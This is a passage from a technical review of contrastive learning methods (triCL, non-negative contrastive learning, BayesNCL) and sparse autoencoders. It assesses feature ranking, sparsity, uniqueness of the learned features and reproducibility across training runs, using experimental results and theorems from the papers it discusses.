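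In the most direct test of the order, the sorted features were cut into consecutive blocks of ten, and each block alone was used to classify images by the labels of their ten nearest neighbours. Accuracy fell slowly over the first blocks, then sharply, and the last blocks contributed almost nothing. The sharp fall came earlier on CIFAR-10. This suggests that S separates informative features from uninformative ones better than it orders the informative ones.

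A second test used linear classifiers, each trained on 20 of the 256 CIFAR-10 features. The 20 highest-ranked features did better than the middle 20 (features 119 to 138), which did better than the 20 lowest-ranked. The top 20 also did clearly better than 20 randomly chosen features of an SCL model.

The retrieval test is the most like a search engine. For each ImageNet-100 query, the researchers collected the 100 images with the highest cosine similarity to it and scored how well images of the query's class filled the top of the list. The first 50 of triCL's features scored about as well as all 512. With randomly chosen SCL features, the score kept rising as the researchers added more.

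Finally, they took networks trained on ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs and fitted linear classifiers to a stylised version of the dataset, in which the objects keep their shapes but take on the textures of paintings. Each classifier used 40 features, either from the top, middle or bottom of the ranking or, for comparison, chosen at random from the SCL features. The top 40 again did best, so the ranking remained useful despite a considerable change in the images' appearance.

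The tests that compare blocks within one triCL model are good evidence that, on these datasets, features with large entries in S carry more information about the class. But every test used object recognition, which a ranking by stability between views should suit, because cropping and colour distortion usually leave the object recognisable. The ranking would probably be less useful for searching images by colour, since training with colour distortion gives colour features a lower rank. None of the tests used data such as the bird photographs, where the background may be more stable than the object.

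### Random features are a weak baseline

The comparisons with SCL show that 20, 40 or 50 ranked features are better than the same number chosen without a ranking. But few users would choose features that way, because they could run PCA on the trained SCL features and keep the leading components, which in the ideal case are triCL's features in triCL's order. Zhang and colleagues did not include this baseline, so it is unclear from their results whether learning S during training gives a better short list than running PCA afterwards.

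The full set of 512 features may also be a weak baseline in the retrieval test. The decorrelation penalty pushes every feature towards a mean square of 1, so plain cosine similarity gives the last feature as much weight as the first, whereas triCL's own similarity weights them by S. If the last few hundred features are mostly noise, they may lower the full set's score and make it easy for 50 features to match. Zhang and colleagues describe no weighting by S in this test. Ranking the images by f(x)ᵀS f(x′) with all 512 features would have been a stronger baseline.

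The nearest-neighbour and retrieval results are also harder to connect to the theory. Johnson and colleagues warn that their optimality result, which concerns linear prediction, may not apply to nearest-neighbour methods.

All of the ranking tests use the projector's output, which most users discard. triCL does not rank the backbone features that those users keep. For the search engine, the relevant comparison would be between the top 50 projector features and a 50-number summary of the backbone's output, such as one produced by PCA.

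### Accuracy with all features

When they compared complete representations, Zhang and colleagues did use the backbone alone. They either trained a linear classifier on the frozen backbone for 50 passes or fine-tuned the whole network, classifier included, for 30. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test | SCL | triCL with the SCL loss | SimCLR | triCL with the SimCLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
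| Linear, CIFAR-10 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Linear, CIFAR-100 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| Linear, ImageNet-100 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| Fine-tuned, CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| Fine-tuned, CIFAR-100 | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuned, ImageNet-100 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 75.6 |

Across the twelve pairs of figures, triCL is ahead in six, behind in five and level in one, with an average gain of less than 0.2 points. Adding S and the penalty evidently does little harm to the backbone. Zhang and colleagues claim "significant improvements on some tasks", citing fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.8%. They don't report how much the results vary between repeated training runs. Sampling error from the 10,000 test images alone gives each of those two accuracies a standard error of about half a point, and variation between runs would add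 to it. The 1.7-point gain is the largest of the twelve differences, and the second largest is a 1.1-point loss for triCL on ImageNet-100.

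## Why did the authors turn to non-negative features?

A feature can be the same in every training run and still be hard to interpret. In the ideal case, triCL's first feature is constant, and the decorrelation constraint then forces every other feature to average zero over all views, so each must be positive on some images and negative on others. One feature might be positive on dogs and ships and negative on cats and lorries. Most images also have non-zero values on most features, so working out what the network has detected in an image means weighing hundreds of numbers.

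The three triCL researchers and Yaoyu Guo took up this problem in their 2024 paper on non-negative contrastive learning (NCL). They wanted each feature to be positive on one group of similar images and zero on all others.

### One extra step at the output

NCL passes the projector's output through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The loss stays the same. With the spectral loss, the training problem becomes

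minimise ‖Ā − FFᵀ‖², with every entry of F zero or positive

This is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), applied to the same matrix Ā that SCL and triCL factorise. NMF suits Ā because the matrix's entries come from probabilities and are never negative. Wang and colleagues recount that Lee and Seung applied NMF to photographs of faces in 1999 and obtained features that each covered one region of the face, while the components from PCA had no clear meaning. triCL's ideal features are those that PCA extracts from SCL, so NCL differs from triCL much as NMF differs from PCA.

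The non-negativity constraint also produces zeros. In ordinary contrastive learning, two unrelated images can have an inner product of zero because positive terms cancel negative ones. NCL has no negative terms, so the inner product is zero only if no feature is positive on both images. About 90% of NCL's features were zero on any given image with SimCLR's loss, and about 70% with the spectral loss on CIFAR-10. A more traditional way to produce zeros, penalizing the absolute size of the features, gave only 0.03% zeros and a lower linear accuracy (87.2%, against 88.6% for NCL).

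Some features end up at zero on every image (86 of 512 in one case). A ReLU passes back no gradient when its input is negative, so training cannot easily revive these features. Wang and colleagues tried keeping the ReLU's output while computing gradients from GELU, a similar function that passes back some gradient for negative inputs. This helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but did worse than the plain ReLU on ImageNet-100.

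### Why non-negative features resist rotation

Wang and colleagues describe the ideal NCL features by supposing that images fall into latent classes, which are unlabelled groups such as one particular type of car. They assume that the two views of a positive pair come independently from the same latent class. If there are as many features as classes, one best solution is

φ_c(x) = P(c | x) / √P(c)

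Feature c is the probability that view x belongs to class c, scaled up if the class is rare. By Bayes' rule, the inner product of two such lists is

φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) = Σ P(c | x) P(c | x′) / P(c) = p(x, x′) / (p(x) p(x′))

where the sum runs over the classes. This reproduces Ā exactly, so the factorisation error is zero.

Their Theorem 5 states that this solution is unique up to the order of the features, provided that every class has at least one view that belongs to it alone. Any other exact solution must have the form F = ΦT, where Φ holds the ideal features and T is a rotation matrix. A view that belongs only to class c has a single non-zero feature, so multiplying its feature list by T gives a multiple of row c of T. This row cannot contain negative numbers because the features in F are non-negative. The same holds for every class, so T has no negative entries. The rows of T are also at right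 angles to each other, which for non-negative rows means that no two are positive in the same place. With k rows and k places, each row must have exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1, so T can only reorder the features.

triCL's theorem fixes the order of the features and leaves their signs open. NCL's theorem fixes the signs and leaves the order open.

### The dog and the cat with non-negative features

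The toy case of the dog and cat photographs shows that the two guarantees fail under different conditions. Suppose first that each view comes from only one photograph. NCL then has one feature per photograph, with values (√2, 0) on the dog-like view and (0, √2) on the cat-like view, and only the order of the features can change. triCL's eigenvalues are equal in this case, so its features can rotate freely. NCL's solution is one of triCL's many best solutions.

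Now let each photograph give the other's view once in ten. triCL's features are fixed up to sign, but no view belongs to one photograph alone any more, and Theorem 5 does not apply. The features can turn by up to 6.3 degrees in either direction before one of them becomes negative:

| NCL solution | Dog-like view | Cat-like view |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal class probabilities | (1.27, 0.14) | (0.14, 1.27) |
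| Turned 6.3 degrees one way | (1.28, 0) | (0.28, 1.25) |
| Turned 6.3 degrees the other way | (1.25, 0.28) | (0, 1.28) |

All three rows have the same inner products and the same loss. If each photograph gives the other's view only one time in a hundred, the range shrinks to 0.6 degrees. If each photograph also had one view that the other could never produce, such as a close-up of the dog's collar, the range would be zero. So as images share fewer views, NCL's features become better determined, but the difference in loss that fixes triCL's features disappears.

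The constraints of the two methods conflict if they are combined by adding a ReLU to triCL. If two features are never negative and their product averages zero, they can never both be positive on the same view. Every view would then have at most one non-zero feature, which is too rigid for views that belong partly to two classes.

### How many classes are there?

Real photographs share few views, which seems to favour NCL, but the theorem needs at least as many features as latent classes. It is unclear what the latent classes of a photo collection are. Wang and colleagues note that each photograph can count as its own class, which makes the assumption about positive pairs true by definition. But there are then tens of thousands of classes and at most 2,048 features, too few for the theorem.

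NCL's loss doesn't always favour features that group similar images. If NCL is trained with two features on two photographs of dogs and one of an aeroplane, with no shared views, the lowest possible factorisation error is 1. The model can reach it with one feature for both dogs and one for the aeroplane, but also with one feature for the first dog and the aeroplane and one for the second dog. In practice, slight overlaps between images and the network's own tendencies would determine which grouping it learns.

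Defining classes more broadly, such as by type of car, would give fewer classes. But the assumption about positive pairs would then be doubtful, because two crops of one photograph share lighting and background that a second photograph of the same type of car lacks. Wang and colleagues take the inactive features as a sign that features outnumber classes. This is weak evidence, since ReLU outputs can also get stuck at zero for reasons unrelated to the data.

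Wang and colleagues' experiments support the theory best where the classes are known. When they formed positive pairs from different CIFAR-10 images with the same label, which makes the ten labels the latent classes, NCL concentrated its activity in ten features. They also searched an ordinary CIFAR-10 model for views that belong to a single class. About 70% of images activated fewer than 20 features, but only 16 images activated as few as two, and none activated just one. They attribute this to noisy training and consider the assumption that single-class views exist approximately true. As with triCL, no experiment compares the features of two separately trained models.

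### Ranking by expected activation

Like triCL, NCL can supply a short list of features for a search engine. triCL learns its ranking S during training, whereas Wang and colleagues rank NCL's features afterwards by their expected activation,

EA(fᵢ) = E[fᵢ(x) / ‖f(x)‖]

which is the feature's average value after scaling each image's list to length one.

If every view belongs to one latent class, the scaled list has a single 1, and a feature's expected activation is the probability of its class. The ranking then measures how common a class is, while triCL's ranking measures how stable a feature is between views. Common classes come first even if a user is searching for something rare, and an image has only zeros left if its class's feature ranks too low to be kept.

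On ImageNet-100, Wang and colleagues kept 512 of 2,048 projector features and compared SimCLR with its non-negative version. Retrieval here means how well images of the query's class fill the ten closest matches, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Features kept | Linear accuracy, SimCLR | Linear accuracy, NCL | Retrieval, SimCLR | Retrieval, NCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 10.9 | 14.2 |
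| Random 512 | 66.2 | 64.3 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| Top 512 by expected activation | 66.5 | 68.9 | 10.2 | 14.2 |

NCL lost no accuracy when the features were chosen by rank, but lost 4.6 points when they were chosen at random. On stylised images, its accuracy was 19.8% with the same 512 ranked features and 19.9% with the full set. SimCLR lost little either way, presumably because rotation spreads the information over all its features. Part of NCL's result may be easy to achieve, since many of its features are active on only a few images and dropping them has little effect. The NCL paper cites triCL but does not test against it, so there is no direct comparison of the two rankings.

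Wang and colleagues measured disentanglement with SEPIN, a score that estimates how much information about the image a feature carries that the other features lack. Averaged over the ten best features and multiplied by 100, it was 5.93 for NCL and 0.79 for SimCLR. Over all features the two were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.47, so the gain is limited to a minority of features. On dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes with known factors, NCL raised a standard score for matching features to factors from 0.037 to 0.065. Both values are low on a scale that ends at 1, so they show little sign of factor recovery. Across three datasets, the backbone's accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points with a linear classifier and 0.9 with fine-tuning.

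### Features that many classes share

A photograph of a bird and one of an aeroplane may both contain blue sky. In *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026) argue that such shared features are a problem for NCL. Matching two views of the bird pushes the sky feature up, while comparing the bird with the aeroplane pushes it down, so its gradient fluctuates. In NCL models trained on CIFAR-100, the most frequently active features had the most variable gradients.

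Their method, BayesNCL, adds a small network that selects which features to switch off for each image before the comparison. A penalty keeps the number of features left on near a preset level. On ImageNet-100, semantic consistency, the share of images activating a feature that belong to that feature's most common class, rose from 14.9% with NCL to 36.1% with BayesNCL. On CIFAR-10, it rose only from 53.8% to 56.5%. Linear accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 70.4%, slightly above NCL's 69.6%.

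Cui and colleagues motivate the gates with an ideal similarity zᵀWz′, where the diagonal matrix W weights each feature by the inverse of its frequency. This has the same form as triCL's f(x)ᵀS f(x′), except that W is not learned. NCL's ideal features already include this weighting, because each has a factor of 1/√P(c) and multiplying two of them in the inner product gives 1/P(c).

The theory also supports the gates less than the results do. According to their theorem, training switches off a feature that is present in a fraction π of images if π(1 − π) falls below a threshold. A threshold that removes a sky found in 99% of photographs would also remove a feature found in 1%, which they want to keep, because π(1 − π) is the same for both. Since π(1 − π) is largest at one half, the background would be among the last features removed from a collection of bird photographs where half the backgrounds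 are water. The rule therefore does not fix the misleading ranking that such data can cause in triCL. The experiments compare BayesNCL with SimCLR and NCL but not with triCL.

### Sparse codes for models already trained

Much of the later work makes features sparse only after a model has been trained. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the model's internal vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary.

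In *Beyond Interpretability* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues, again including all three triCL researchers, tested whether features with a single meaning have advantages beyond being readable. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet-100 after replacing 90% of the training labels with wrong ones. Accuracy was 34.4% with SimCLR's features, 45.9% with a sparse autoencoder on top of them and 48.1% with NCL. With correct labels, all three were between 66% and 67%. A linear classifier can undo any rotation, so uniqueness alone cannot explain the gain, and sparsity is the likelier cause. The researchers did not test triCL, but they cited it as an example of earlier approaches that "hardly scale to large-scale data with competitive performance". This concern may explain why they moved on, but they offered no experiment to support it, and triCL's accuracy with all features on ImageNet-100 was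 close to that of ordinary contrastive learning.

Yifei Wang also worked on two extensions of NCL with other groups. *Beyond Spectral Decomposition* (Duan, Wen and colleagues, 2024) factorises the same matrix Ā as triCL but treats the features as random quantities, which gives an uncertainty estimate for each image. Its method has no counterpart to S.

The other extension addresses the search engine's problem. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, convert a finished model's output into a longer list in which only a few numbers, for example 32, are non-zero. Their method, CSR, keeps different features for each image, whereas triCL would keep the same 50 for every image. They compared CSR with Matryoshka learning, which trains a model so that the first few numbers of its output are useful on their own. For the same amount of computation, CSR did better by 9% on ImageNet classification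 and 15% on text retrieval.

Wen and colleagues cite NCL's Theorem 5 as a guarantee for CSR, but the theorem does not easily apply. In their contrastive loss, each code's positive partner is the code itself, so every image is its own latent class, and ImageNet has over a million images but only some thousands of features. The objective also contains a reconstruction term that the theorem does not cover. Inactive features remain a problem too. A successor, *CSRv2* (2026), works with two active features per input and reduces the share of features that never activate from 80% to 20%.

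### Sparse autoencoders that differ between runs

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries, which has revived the question triCL set out to answer. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call a sparse autoencoder identifiable if separate runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. This is close to triCL's sign identifiability but allows small errors. They also prove that a stable dictionary is not enough for identifiability, since some dictionaries allow several equally good codes for the same input.

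Surprisingly, they name non-negative codes as one of the obstacles. If a code cannot be negative, the dictionary needs two opposite entries for each direction in which activations vary both ways. This wastes capacity and means that classical uniqueness theorems don't apply to the dictionary. NCL avoids this problem because it factorises a matrix with no negative values, while a sparse autoencoder has to rebuild vectors that contain both signs.

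Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello trained each model several times and matched the features between runs. On activations of the language model Pythia-160M, allowing negative codes raised the overlap between two runs' active features from 0.40 to 0.63, where 1 means the two sets are identical. On the vision model DINOv2, the overlap stayed at about 0.52. Their most elaborate version was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data but less stable than the standard model on both real datasets.

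Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, kept the codes non-negative but found them by solving a small optimisation problem for each input instead of using a single pass through an encoder. Across two vision and two language models, the matched dictionary entries of separate runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and the codes had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 1.9% and 13.3% higher than those of the best competing method on each measure. Non-negative codes can therefore be fairly reproducible, although the results on real models fell well short of the nearly perfect recovery on synthetic data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests one possible reason. Its theorems guarantee full recovery of the true features when they are extremely sparse and do not overlap, a condition much like the one under which NCL's solution is unique and triCL's is not.
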